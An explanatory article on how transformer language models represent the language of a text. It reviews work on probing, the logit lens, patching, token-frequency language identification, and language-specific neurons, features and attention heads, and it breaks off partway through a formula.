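# How early layers of language models represent which language a text is in, and what path patching shows about it

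## What a language model has to know about language, and where it could keep it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Most such models handle many languages, even when English dominates their training data. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training text of Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, was 89.70% English, 0.17% German and 0.13% Chinese. Llama 2 can still continue a Chinese text in Chinese. Its only input is the text of the prompt, so it has to compute the language from the words. Sometimes this fails and a model replies fluently in an unintended language, which researchers call language confusion (*Language Defaults Before Content*, 2026).

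Language identity is the information inside a model about which natural language is in use. To ask where a model stores it, we need to know where it could be stored.

### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of similar layers. The French sentence *Le contraire de "petit" est "* breaks off after an opening quotation mark, and the next word should be *grand*.

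A program called a tokenizer first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are entries from a fixed list (32,000 for Llama 2). The most widely used method keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones, according to *From Tokens to Words* (2024). The model then looks up a stored vector for each token, called its embedding, which has 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama 2 model. The embedding depends only on the token, so a straight quotation mark starts with the same vector in a French sentence as in an English one.

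From there each position in the sentence has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds something. Wendler and colleagues write the update as

$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right)$$

where $h_i^{(j)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $j$, and $f_j$ is the computation in that layer. Because each layer only adds, the vector at any depth is the embedding plus the sum of all the outputs so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, draw a consequence that matters for language: once a layer has written something into the stream, it stays there unless a later layer removes it.

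Each layer writes to the stream through many attention heads, which run in parallel, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. It computes a vector from each position's stream, takes a weighted sum of these vectors, and adds a transformed version of the sum to the stream at the current position. The weights in this sum determine which positions the information comes from, and a separate set of matrices determines what the head copies. The MLP transforms the vector at each position independently.

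After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last-token position by a matrix called the unembedding. This gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, with each token's probability proportional to $e$ raised to its logit.

The last token in the example is a quotation mark, whose embedding has almost nothing to do with French. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers could only predict the next token from the present one, since nothing would move information between positions. So if the model favours a French word after this quotation mark, attention heads must have carried some clue there from *Le*, *contraire* or *est*, directly or through positions in between. We can't tell from the architecture alone which heads do this, at what depth, or whether they copy something like "this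 text is French" or bits of word content from which a later MLP computes the language.

There is some evidence that the clue to which language a text is in can arrive in early layers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, on an antonym sentence in English, French and Chinese. They found features (directions that an auxiliary network had learned to pick out) at the last-token position in the first few layers that were active when the surrounding text was in a particular language. Some responded specifically to an opening quotation mark in that language. When the researchers replaced the features for one language with those for another, the model answered in the new language.

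### Three things that go by one name

Studies use "language identity" for at least three different properties, and in an ordinary French text all three have the same value.

One is the language of a single token. This is often undefined. Wendler and colleagues give the example of "an", a token common in English, French and German, and *grand*, from the example above, is also an English word. To get clean measurements, they had to drop any word whose French, German or Russian form began with the same token as its English translation. This left 56 French words, compared with 139 Chinese ones.

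The language of the passage so far is a different property, because it depends on context. "An" in the middle of a German paragraph is a German token, but only the neighbouring words show this. At the start of a text, there may be no neighbouring words yet. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that features active on most tokens of a language tend to be inactive at the beginnings of sequences, where French, English and German are hard to tell apart. Both properties concern the input language, which is the language in which a token or passage of the prompt is written.

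The output language is the language in which the model is about to write. In a translation prompt, it differs from the input language. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) used prompts with five worked examples, such as *English: "computer" - Français: "ordinateur"*, followed by the unfinished line *English: "cloud" - Français: "*. The right next token is "nu", the start of *nuage*. The word to translate is English, the passage is a mixture, and the output language is French. A researcher could therefore find "English" in the activations at *cloud* and "French" at the final quotation mark, and both findings could be correct.

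Such prompts also allow the input and output languages to vary separately. Replacing the English words with their German equivalents leaves the answer as *nuage*. Replacing the French label and examples with Italian ones changes the answer, although *cloud* stays where it was. If an experiment on plain French text found a French signal in some layer, the signal could reflect the words already read or the word about to come, and the data would not distinguish between them. The same problem affects two other tasks that Wendler and colleagues used, repeating a Chinese word and filling a gap in a Chinese sentence, because the input and output languages are the same by design.

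Outside such designed prompts, models often infer the output language from the input. *OLA* (2026) examined replies to prompts that mixed Korean into English sentences without stating which language the reply should use. The more of the prompt was in Korean script, the more often the models answered in Korean. They were also significantly more likely to answer in the language of the prompt's last word, whatever its grammatical role. These behavioural findings don't locate a mechanism inside the model, but they suggest that one might tally cues from individual tokens and give extra weight to recent ones.

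### What counts as early

Layer numbers are hard to compare across models because the models differ so much in depth. The layer counts that Wendler and colleagues give for Llama 2, and those that Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, give for GPT-2, an older family from OpenAI, put layer 6 in very different places:

| Model | Layers | Depth of layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
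| GPT-2 small | 12 | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 19% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 15% |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 13% |
| Llama 2 70B | 80 | 8% |

"Early layers" means roughly the first quarter of a model's layers, which is 3 of 12 in GPT-2 small and 20 of 80 in Llama 2 70B. Some papers number layers from zero, which shifts each layer's number by one. That hardly matters in Llama 2 70B, but in GPT-2 small one layer is about 8% of the model's depth.

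There is some evidence for comparing layers across models by their fractional depth. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, ran 2,048 web texts through 24 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each text, at each layer, they listed the ten other texts with the most similar activations. The lists changed from layer to layer within a model, but for every pair of models, they were more alike on average at proportional depths than at other depths. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) similarly reports that small transformers trained on artificial data, when given more layers, spread the same computation over all of them. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) finds that layers begin to lose influence on the output at a stable fraction of depth across model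 sizes.

But matching layers by fractional depth is least reliable in the early layers, which are the ones that matter here. When Wolfram and Schein compared an 80-layer Llama model with the 32-layer Mistral-7B, the early layers matched almost one-to-one, while the middle layers of the larger model corresponded to fewer layers in the smaller one. They suggest that the first 15 to 20 layers generally match one-to-one, perhaps because a model of any size has to parse its input. Those layers are 19–25% of an 80-layer model but 47–63% of a 32-layer one. So for a language signal at layer 8 of 80 (10%), the best match in a 32-layer model may be nearer to layer 8 (25%) than to layer 3 (9%). It therefore helps to give the layer number and the total number of layers alongside the fraction.

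### What else the early layers do

Lad and colleagues proposed that transformers work through four "stages of inference". The first layers assemble word pieces into words, later ones build up features of the text, those past the midpoint turn the features into candidate next tokens, and the last ones sharpen the choice. They based this on experiments in which they deleted single layers or swapped adjacent ones. Most models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy when the change was in the middle layers, but deleting or moving the first layer severely damaged their predictions. They present the scheme as a hypothesis. The boundaries are fuzzy, stages can overlap, the measurements average over many kinds of token, and the largest model they studied had 6.9 billion parameters.

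Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested the assembly of words, or detokenization, more directly. (*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to neurons that responded to "Libertarian" when it was split into "Libert" and "arian".) They took English words that a model normally receives whole, such as "poor", and split them into pieces, "po" and "or". In Llama 2 7B, attention in the second of the 32 layers (6% of depth) carried a signal from the first piece to the last, and the MLP in the same layer combined it with what was already there. Attention and the MLP had the same roles in all twelve models they tested, within the first 6–30% of layers. The number of layers needed depended on how the model encodes word order rather than on its size, which is another reason not to rely too much on fractions of depth.

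This makes language identity harder to find, since word assembly and language recognition would share the same few layers. Lindsey and colleagues saw Claude 3.5 Haiku piece together *contraire* from several tokens in the French sentence. An early feature that is active on French text may detect French, or it may detect one French word. *Tracing Multilingual Representations* found that language-specific features in early layers often correspond to the content of a single token rather than to language alone.

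The stages picture also has a multilingual version, which *Language Defaults Before Content* summarises from recent work: early layers map the input into a shared space, middle layers operate in it, and late layers project the result into a particular output language. A shared space for meaning doesn't require the model to discard information about the input language. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) reports four experiments that could recover language at every depth of Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, including the middle layers. The residual stream has thousands of dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues note that a single head often operates on only 64 or 128 of them, which leaves room for meaning, input language and output language side by side.

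### Measuring a preference for one language

To find which parts of a model control its output language, researchers need a number that tracks that language. They usually use the logit difference, the score of one candidate next token minus the score of another. Suppose a model gives "nu" a logit of 14 and "cloud" a logit of 11 after the prompt *English: "cloud" - Français: "*. The difference is 3, and because softmax exponentiates the scores, the French token is $e^3$, or about 20, times as probable as the English one. If disabling an attention head changes the scores to 12 and 13, the difference becomes −1, and the English token is about 2.7 times as probable as the French one.

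Subtracting one score from the other cancels whatever raises both equally, such as evidence that the answer has to do with clouds, and leaves mostly the choice of language. The difference ignores every other token, so both candidates might be very improbable. A fall from 3 to 0 is also ambiguous, because an intervention that ruins the model's predictions altogether would bring the difference to 0 too. A clearly negative value is better evidence that the output language has switched.

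### Reading and intervening

To read information from a model, researchers record its activations during an ordinary run and test what they can recover from them. For instance, they can train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the text's language from an activation vector. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but later parts of the model may not use it.

Intervening means changing something inside the model during a run and measuring the effect on the output. Activation patching, for instance, copies an activation from one run into another, and path patching limits the copy to a single route. If the intervention moves the logit difference from French towards English, the changed part affects the output language for those prompts, provided that the change has not simply damaged the computation.

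The two can suggest different answers to the same question. Wendler and colleagues read Llama 2 with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the vectors of intermediate layers as if they were final. On prompts that asked for a Chinese translation, the first half of the layers gave almost no probability to either the Chinese word or its English equivalent. The probability of the English word then rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it, spiking only in the last five layers (the final 16% of the 32-layer model and the final 6% of the 80-layer one). *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) finds the same late rise in two more multilingual models, Aya-23-8B and Apertus-8B, with English a weaker competitor. Lindsey and colleagues, however, could change the output language of Claude 3.5 Haiku by intervening in the first few layers, which the late rise alone would not suggest.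 These results come from different models, so they don't directly contradict each other. But the lens only detects information that already has the form of an output word, so an instruction to write Chinese could sit in the residual stream for many layers without registering. Dumas and colleagues note that probing and the logit lens give useful insight into representations but are not causal.

Probing and patching give consistent results for word assembly. Busigin and Pinter used patching to find the depth at which Llama 2 7B puts a split word together, then fitted a simple probe at that depth. Given one word that the model would later assemble successfully and one that it would not, the probe ranked them correctly 94% of the time.

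## Reading language from tokens and early activations

A text's tokens contain strong clues to its language before the model's first layer runs. For example, French and Spanish use tokens at different rates, and those rates alone are usually enough to tell the two languages apart. In *What Language is This?*, Meister, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) built a language identifier, UniLID, on this idea.

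UniLID adapts UnigramLM, a tokenization method that treats a text as a series of independent draws from a table of token probabilities. It uses one vocabulary for all languages but estimates a separate table for each. There are often several ways to cut a string into tokens ("hello" could be "he" and "llo", or "hell" and "o"), so UniLID finds the most probable cut under each language's table. It then multiplies the probabilities of the tokens and compares the languages with Bayes' rule. If French and Spanish cut the text in the same way, the comparison is

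$$\frac{P(\text{French} \mid \text{text})}{P(\text{Spanish} \mid \text{text})} = \frac{P(\text{French})}{P(\text{Spanish})} \times \prod_i \frac{\phi_{\text{fr}}(v_i)}{\phi_{\text{es}}(v_i)}$$

where $\phi_{\text{fr}}(v_i)$ is the probability of token $v_i$ in the French table. Meister and colleagues treat all languages as equally likely beforehand, so the first fraction on the right is 1.

In the French phrase *son long voyage* ("his long journey"), "son" might be 1.5 times as frequent in French as in Spanish (where it means "they are"), "long" 4 times and "voyage" 10 times. Multiplying these invented ratios gives odds of 60 to 1 for French, or a probability of 60/61, about 98%. The strongest token alone would have given 91%. But all three tokens are also English words. If English were a candidate too, the phrase would be harder for UniLID to classify, because UniLID ignores word order and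 so couldn't detect that the phrase isn't English.

With five labelled texts per language, Meister and colleagues reached 69% accuracy, and with 50 they reached 93%. On a test set of 1,940 languages, after some calibration, UniLID had an average F1 score of 0.956 (F1 combines missed and false identifications, and 1 is perfect). Closely related varieties were harder. Languages such as Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian share most of their spelling and many of their word pieces. On a dialect benchmark, UniLID scored 0.72 and fastText, a widely used identifier, scored 0.53.

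A system with no neural network can identify the language of most passages, so a researcher who reads the language from a model's activations may find little information that wasn't already in the tokens.

### From token counts to vectors

A transformer's token embeddings contain at least some of the information needed to identify a text's language. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, trained small classifiers to tell from a token's embedding alone whether the token contained a given letter. With embeddings from GPT-J, an English model, the average F1 score was 93.7 out of 100, against 48.4 with random vectors. Embeddings from a multilingual model gave scores of 76 to 81 for the Latin, Devanagari, Arabic and Cyrillic alphabets. Spelling is a good clue to language, but the experiment didn't test whether classifiers could identify a token's language.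 Arabic, Farsi and Malay, for example, can all be written in Arabic script.

To test for language directly, researchers usually train a linear probe. It takes an activation vector $h$ and gives each language $\ell$ a probability:

$$p(\ell \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_\ell \cdot h + b_\ell)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k \cdot h + b_k)}$$

Training adjusts the weight vectors $w$ and the constants $b$ on labelled examples while the language model itself stays fixed. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new text. For two languages, the log of the odds is

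$$\log \frac{p(\text{fr} \mid h)}{p(\text{es} \mid h)} = (w_{\text{fr}} - w_{\text{es}}) \cdot h + (b_{\text{fr}} - b_{\text{es}})$$

The vector $w_{\text{fr}} - w_{\text{es}}$ is a language direction. The further $h$ lies along it, the more confident the probe is of French.

This resembles the calculation in UniLID, whose log odds are also a sum. For *son long voyage*, the logs are 0.41, 1.39 and 2.30, which add up to 4.09, the log of 60. If each token's embedding had a component along the language direction equal to the log of that token's ratio, adding up the embeddings would amount to applying Bayes' rule. An attention head that spread its attention evenly would instead produce the average, 1.36, which still favours French. This is only an argument that a single layer of attention could be enough to identify a language. It doesn't show that trained models do it this way.

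### Probing whole sentences

Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained linear probes on six open models to identify a sentence's language from the vector at its last token. They used 5,000 training sentences and 2,500 test sentences in each of five languages (English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese), so chance accuracy is 20%.

| Model | Embedding | After first layer | Mean over layers | Last layer |
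|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.0% | 99.8% | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| OpenMath2-8B | 20.0% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 97.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.9% | 98.6% | 95.2% | 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 17.8% | 95.0% | 92.9% | 96.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.9% | 93.4% | 85.5% | 88.4% |
| OpenR1-7B | 18.5% | 92.8% | 94.0% | 97.2% |

In all six models, accuracy rose from about chance to over 90% in the first layer, which is 3% of the way through Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers. Kim and Lee also report an overall average of 99.8%, but that doesn't match their means for the individual models.

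The probe only saw the last token, so the embeddings may contain language information despite the scores in the first column. In OpenMath2-8B, those accuracy scores were 20% for English, 0% for Spanish and Chinese, and 40% for French and German. Five training runs would give this pattern if the probe in each run assigned every sentence to a single language, which it would do if nearly all the sentences ended in the same token. If so, the last token was as uninformative as the quotation mark in the French antonym sentence, and accuracy jumps after the first layer because attention brings in information from the rest of the sentence.

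The low scores in GPT-OSS-20B are odd. Chinese should be the easiest of the five languages to identify, since it is the only one with its own script, but the probe's accuracy on Chinese averaged 71.6% and fell to 59.2% at the last layer. A probe with a hidden layer, which can learn more complicated boundaries, averaged 80.1%. It seems more likely that the linear probe failed than that the model stopped representing which text was Chinese.

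*The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to distrust low probe scores. It trained probes to tell Hindi sentences in Devanagari script from the same sentences in Latin letters, and did the same for Arabic. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was near chance in the early layers and near perfect in the later ones. Yet the two versions of a sentence share almost no tokens, so the difference must be present from the embeddings on. A rise in probe accuracy therefore doesn't always mean that the information first appears at that layer. Kim and Lee's probe identified Chinese 99.5% of the time after the first layer of the same model. They rescaled every vector before probing, which may account for part of the gap if early vectors are small. In Aya-Expanse-8B, the script probe did well at most layers, but Gurgurov and colleagues suspect that it was overfitting.

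How well a probe can identify a text's language from a layer depends on the kind of separation it tests for. *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Lopo, Habibi and colleagues, 2025) compared a linear probe with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a sentence the language of the sentences with the most similar vectors. The comparison used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with 24 layers, and translated sentences in about 200 languages. At the first, middle and last layers, the linear probe's F1 scores were 94, 92 and 92, while the nearest-neighbour classifier's were 84, 55 and 72.

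Translations of the same sentence were also most alike at the middle layer, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.59 at the first layer and 0.38 at the last. So in the middle of the model, a sentence's closest neighbours are often in other languages, presumably because they have similar meanings. But the linear probe still finds a direction that separates the languages.

### Tokens that belong to several languages

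Probing a whole sentence doesn't show how the model treats a single token, which is a harder problem. "Real" is a word in both English and Spanish, and "son" is a word in English, French and Spanish. Using the invented figures above, "son" on its own would indicate a 60% chance of French rather than Spanish, which is weak evidence.

The token "son" appears in both "Her son is tall" and "Ellos son altos" (Spanish for "they are tall"). In the first layer, attention heads can move information to "son" from "Her" in one sentence and from "Ellos" in the other. The MLP then receives two different vectors for the same token, and later layers can treat one as a noun and the other as a verb. If "Son" is the first word of a text, attention has no earlier words to draw on, and the model may have enough evidence to identify the language only at later positions.

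Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, trained a linear classifier to identify the language of a text from the vector of a single token. They took 100 web sentences per language and chose one random position in each, using 80 sentences for training and 20 for testing. In BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model with 24 layers, accuracy started at 57% in the first layer. It rose until layer 5, fell until layer 14 and recovered from layer 15 onwards (21%, 58% and 63% of the model's depth). A larger BLOOM model with 7.1 billion parameters showed a similar trend.

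These numbers aren't directly comparable with Kim and Lee's. The probe had to choose among all the languages that appeared in both the model's training data and the web corpus, so guessing would have done much worse than 20%. Some of the random positions were also near the start of a sentence, where there was little context. The early rise could be explained by attention gradually supplying the missing context. But models also assemble word pieces into words in these layers, and a whole word is easier to assign to a language than a fragment. Separating the two explanations would require probing only at words like "son", which are complete tokens in all the languages concerned, but Riemenschneider and Frank pooled all kinds of tokens.

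### Script, vocabulary, topic and names

A probe that separates English from Chinese may detect only the difference in script. Comparing languages that share a script rules this out. Four of Kim and Lee's five languages use the Latin alphabet, and in Llama-3.1-8B the probe identified each of them at least 99.7% of the time after the first layer, which script alone can't explain.

Kim and Lee draw a stronger conclusion, that models don't separate languages by surface features at all. They assigned every token in the vocabulary to the language direction closest to its embedding, then checked what share of the tokens assigned to each language belonged to it. For Spanish, French and German, at most 2% did. But they identified these languages by special characters such as accented letters, so an ordinary French word like "voyage" didn't count as French. The figures would therefore be low even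 if the directions followed vocabulary closely.

Transliteration complements same-script pairs because it changes the script and keeps the language. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked for units (neurons or sparse features) that were active mainly on one language, first in native script and then in Latin letters. If the units responded to the language itself, the two sets should have been nearly the same. In Llama-3.2-1B, their overlap was typically below 0.3, where 1 would mean identical sets. For neurons, it was highest around layer 9 of 16 (56% of depth), at about 0.3. The units for romanised text had almost no overlap with those for English either. Even romanised Hindi with accents and romanised Hindi without them had largely different units.

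The larger models could translate the romanised text fairly well, so they weren't simply failing to understand it. Many "Hindi" units appear to be units for Hindi in Devanagari specifically. However, transliteration changes the tokens as well as the script, so this experiment can't show which matters more.

Vocabulary is harder to rule out as a cue than script, because a probe can learn that "nous" is French and "nicht" is German even though the two languages share an alphabet. Verma and colleagues found signs that models also rely on such cues. When they shuffled the words in each sentence, the language-specific units mostly stayed the same, and the overlap was often above 0.7 for languages such as Chinese, Korean and Thai. Several languages in the Latin alphabet lost more of their sparse features, which suggests some of these features depend on word sequences. But overall the units behave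 a little like UniLID, which ignores word order and depends on the exact tokens.

Testing a probe on words shared by two languages would prevent it from identifying the language from the word alone. If it could still tell the French "son" from the Spanish one, the information must have come from context. The context still contains words found in only one language, so the result would show that information had reached that position from other words, but not whether the model had formed anything more abstract than a tally of words.

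Topic and names are easier to deal with. Spanish web pages mention Madrid more often than German ones do, and a probe trained on web text, such as Riemenschneider and Frank's, could use this to tell the languages apart. Most of the other studies used translated sentences, which keep the topic the same. They also keep most names the same, at least between languages that share a script. (In Chinese, Bob Dylan's name is written in Chinese characters.) *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* compared questions from different subject areas, such as science and the humanities. Its classifier, which fits a cluster of activations to each language, gave consistent results across subjects, so topic is less likely to explain much of the signal.

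### How much of the work the probe does itself

The remaining controls test whether the probe has learned the task on its own. One is to retrain the probe on shuffled labels and see how well it does. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) compares every result with such a control and a simple baseline. Its probe for speech sounds in Gemma-4-12B reached an F1 score of 0.646 at layer 11 of 48 (23% of depth), while always guessing the most common of the 57 sounds would have scored 0.003. Shuffling the labels can expose overfitting, but it can't show whether the probe relies on script or vocabulary, because it breaks the link between the labels and these cues as well.

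An untrained model is a tougher comparison because its random embeddings still give every token a different vector. A probe can learn from its training sentences which vectors belong to French words, then recognise them in the test sentences. Good accuracy would then not be evidence of what the model had learned. Kaushal and Mahowald reduced this problem in their English tests by putting all forms of a word on the same side of the split between training and test data. Random embeddings then gave no advantage on the letter task. They still scored 70 on a related task, deciding whether one token was part of another, because some strings are more common inside other words. The real embeddings scored 87, so the relevant margin was 17 points rather than 37.

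For language, the closest thing to an untrained model in these studies is an early checkpoint of BLOOM-560M. After 1,000 training steps, Riemenschneider and Frank could accurately identify a text's language from the activations at every layer. After 400,000 steps, accuracy in the early layers was substantially lower. They suggest that the model began with separate representations for each language and later compressed them into shared ones. Because language was easiest to identify from the early layers when the model had barely begun to learn, high accuracy there is weak evidence of a sophisticated mechanism for recognising languages.

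### The same dimensions from layer to layer

Kim and Lee trained a new probe at every layer, so their results don't show whether language is represented in the same place across layers. *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) looked at this more directly by comparing Llama 2 13B's average activation vector at layer 22 of 40 (55% of depth) with that at the final layer. Most of the 5,120 dimensions changed little and a few changed a lot. The same few also changed a lot when the comparison started from a later layer. Fifty sentences in a language were enough to find them.

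In Llama 2 7B, the study took the 400 dimensions (of 4,096) that changed most for each language. Chinese and Japanese shared 193, French and Spanish 152, and French and Japanese 88. Two random sets of 400 would share about 39, so even distant languages overlap more than chance predicts. Some of this overlap may have little to do with language, since a dimension that grows in late layers on any text would appear on every list. The study's other method avoids this problem by comparing translations with English at the final layer. The two methods agreed on 77.6% of the top 50 dimensions but only 44.6% of the top 400, so the highest-ranked dimensions are more trustworthy than the rest.

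These results cover the second half of the model, where it prepares its output. Each sentence was in a single language, so the dimensions could reflect the input language, the output language or both. This comparison doesn't show whether the early layers also represent language in fixed dimensions.

### Presence and use

These results show that information about language is present, but not that the model uses it. Srivastav (2026) also stresses this limit of probing in *Steering the Language Axis*. Unused information can persist through early layers simply because nothing removes it. For example, the embedding of "nicht" differs from that of "nous", and the difference stays in the residual stream unless a later layer removes it. A probe could therefore detect German in successive layers from this difference alone, even if no attention head or MLP responded to it.

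Different probes can also give different results on the same activations. On open-ended questions in languages other than English, *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* found that the logit lens detected much more English than the cluster-based classifier did, especially between 50% and 75% of model depth. Both probes could be measuring their signals accurately, but neither shows which signal the next layer uses. Finding that out requires an intervention, such as Srivastav's, which pushed activations along a language direction.

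## Disabling and steering the parts linked to a language

If a model uses its information about which language a text is in, changing the parts that carry this information should change the language the model writes in. Many researchers start with neurons. An MLP converts the vector at each position into a longer list of numbers before it produces its output. Each number is the activation of one neuron, and a neuron "fires" on a token when its activation is above zero.

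### Neurons that fire mostly on one language

Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, ran texts in different languages through Llama 2 and BLOOM and measured how often each neuron fired on each language. They then scored every neuron by its language activation probability entropy (LAPE). If $p_k$ is the share of tokens in language $k$ on which the neuron fires, then

$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_m p_m}, \qquad \text{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \log p'_k$$

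The first step turns the firing rates into shares that add up to 1. The entropy is low if one or two languages account for most of the total and high if all languages have similar shares. With four languages, it ranges from 0 to $\log 4$, or about 1.39. Here are four invented neurons:

| Neuron | French | Spanish | German | Chinese | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64% | 8% | 5% | 3% | 0.71 |
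| B | 64% | 64% | 64% | 64% | 1.39 |
| C | 64% | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0.69 |
| D | 0.64% | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.03% | 0.71 |

Neuron A's rates add up to 80%, so its shares are 0.8, 0.1, 0.0625 and 0.0375. Neuron D has the same shares, and therefore the same entropy, although it fires on fewer than one French token in 150. To exclude neurons that rarely fire, Tang and colleagues ignored firing rates below the 95th percentile of all measured rates. They then kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. Neuron C would rank slightly ahead of A, even though it fires equally often on French and Spanish. As *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out, the method counts a neuron shared between languages as specific to each of them.

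The results depend heavily on these cut-offs, according to *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025). In that study, a neuron in CodeLlama 7B had to fire on more than 53% of the tokens in at least one language to qualify. Because the cut-offs are relative, the method will find "language-specific" neurons in almost any model, so low entropy alone is weak evidence of specialisation.

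LAPE also measures firing on ordinary text, where the input and output languages are the same. And a neuron that fires on Hindi may be responding to the Devanagari script, as Verma and colleagues' transliteration experiment suggested for neurons chosen by LAPE.

Intervening on the neurons gives stronger evidence. Tang and colleagues steered a model's output language by switching selected neurons on or off. Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, set the activations of language-specific neurons to fixed values while the model generated text. Changing fewer than 1% of all neurons drastically changed the probability of output in the target language.

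Kojima and colleagues found these neurons mainly in "the first and last few layers", regardless of the language or the model's size or variant. This fits the idea that languages share a space in the middle layers. Perhaps the early neurons respond to the input language and the late ones help produce the output language, but changing both groups at once can't show which group switched the output.

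### What later studies of neurons changed

Kojima and colleagues reported an overlap of under 5% between the neurons of different languages. *Language Arithmetics* (2025), which used LAPE, found more sharing between related languages. The methods may partly explain the two findings, since LAPE accepts neurons like C above, while Kojima and colleagues looked for neurons that fire only for one language.

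*Language Arithmetics* also added to or multiplied activations to suppress the unwanted language and strengthen the desired one. This worked better than replacing activations with fixed values, especially for languages with plenty of training data. As the study deactivated more of a language's neurons, the models fell back on other languages.

*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) examined Aya-23, which was trained on a more balanced mix of languages than Llama 2. For prompts that mixed two languages, the language-specific neurons were concentrated in the final layers, unlike in earlier studies. These neurons' activity depended more on the main language of the prompt than on the one mixed in.

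In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schuetze studied the exact points where models switch to an unintended language and traced these switches to failures in the final layers. They compared each model with a version tuned on many languages to identify a small set of neurons, and found that editing those neurons substantially reduced the unintended switching.

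*How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* (ICML 2026), which also studies unintended language switching, proposes that multilingual generation depends on two interacting processes. One maintains the target language, and the other represents the meaning of the response across languages. Unintended switches tend to happen when the second process becomes too influential and weakens control over the language. Fine-tuning a very small set of language-related neurons reduced the switching. This supports the idea that these neurons help maintain the output language, though fine-tuning can also give neurons a role they didn't have before.

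Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that single neurons are the wrong unit to edit, since one neuron often takes part in several unrelated computations. Their method, Neural FOXP2, edits features instead. For every layer of Llama-3 8B, they trained an autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features. They then scored each feature for Hindi in two ways: how much more active it was on a Hindi text than on its English equivalent, and how much a small push on it raised the probability of Hindi tokens. They multiplied the two scores, so a feature had to do well on both.

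Next, they looked for the main directions in which these features changed between English and Hindi, and chose a block of adjacent layers where the directions were strong and stable. In those layers, they pushed the features towards Hindi and subtracted part of the pattern typical of English. They did the same for Spanish. Their main measure was the total probability of tokens in the target language minus that of English tokens at the start of a response:

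| Intervention | Hindi minus English | Spanish minus English |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.55 | −0.52 |
| Instruction to answer in the language | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| Same edit on random features | −0.49 | −0.47 |
| Same edit outside the chosen layers | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Full method | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If these figures hold up, they are good evidence that the chosen features affect the output language, because random features had little effect. They are weaker evidence about depth. Saha and colleagues only considered blocks in the low-to-middle layers, so their search couldn't have chosen a late one. However, edits outside the chosen block did have weaker effects.

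There are also reasons for caution. The task score for the full method fell by 0.01, although Saha and colleagues claim in the abstract that performance improved on translation, question answering and other tasks. When discussing these results, they write that the method "is expected to improve" its two measures of language preference, which is odd wording for a finished experiment.

### Attention heads

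In *Focusing on Language*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) developed the Language Attention Head Importance Score (LAHIS) to find the attention heads that matter for each language.

The obvious approach is to disable each head in turn and measure how much the model's loss rises on text in a given language. (The loss is low when the model gives the actual next token a high probability.) But Aya-23-8B has 1,024 heads, so Liu and colleagues estimated the effects instead. They multiplied the output of each head $i$ by a number $m_i$, where 1 leaves the head unchanged and 0 disables it. The slope of the loss with respect to $m_i$ indicates what would happen if the head were turned down slightly, and one backward pass through the model gives the slopes for all heads together. The score for language $c$ is

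$$\text{LAHIS}_c(i) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in c}\left[\left|m_i \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial m_i}\right| \cdot \mathbb{1}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial m_i} < 0\right)\right]$$

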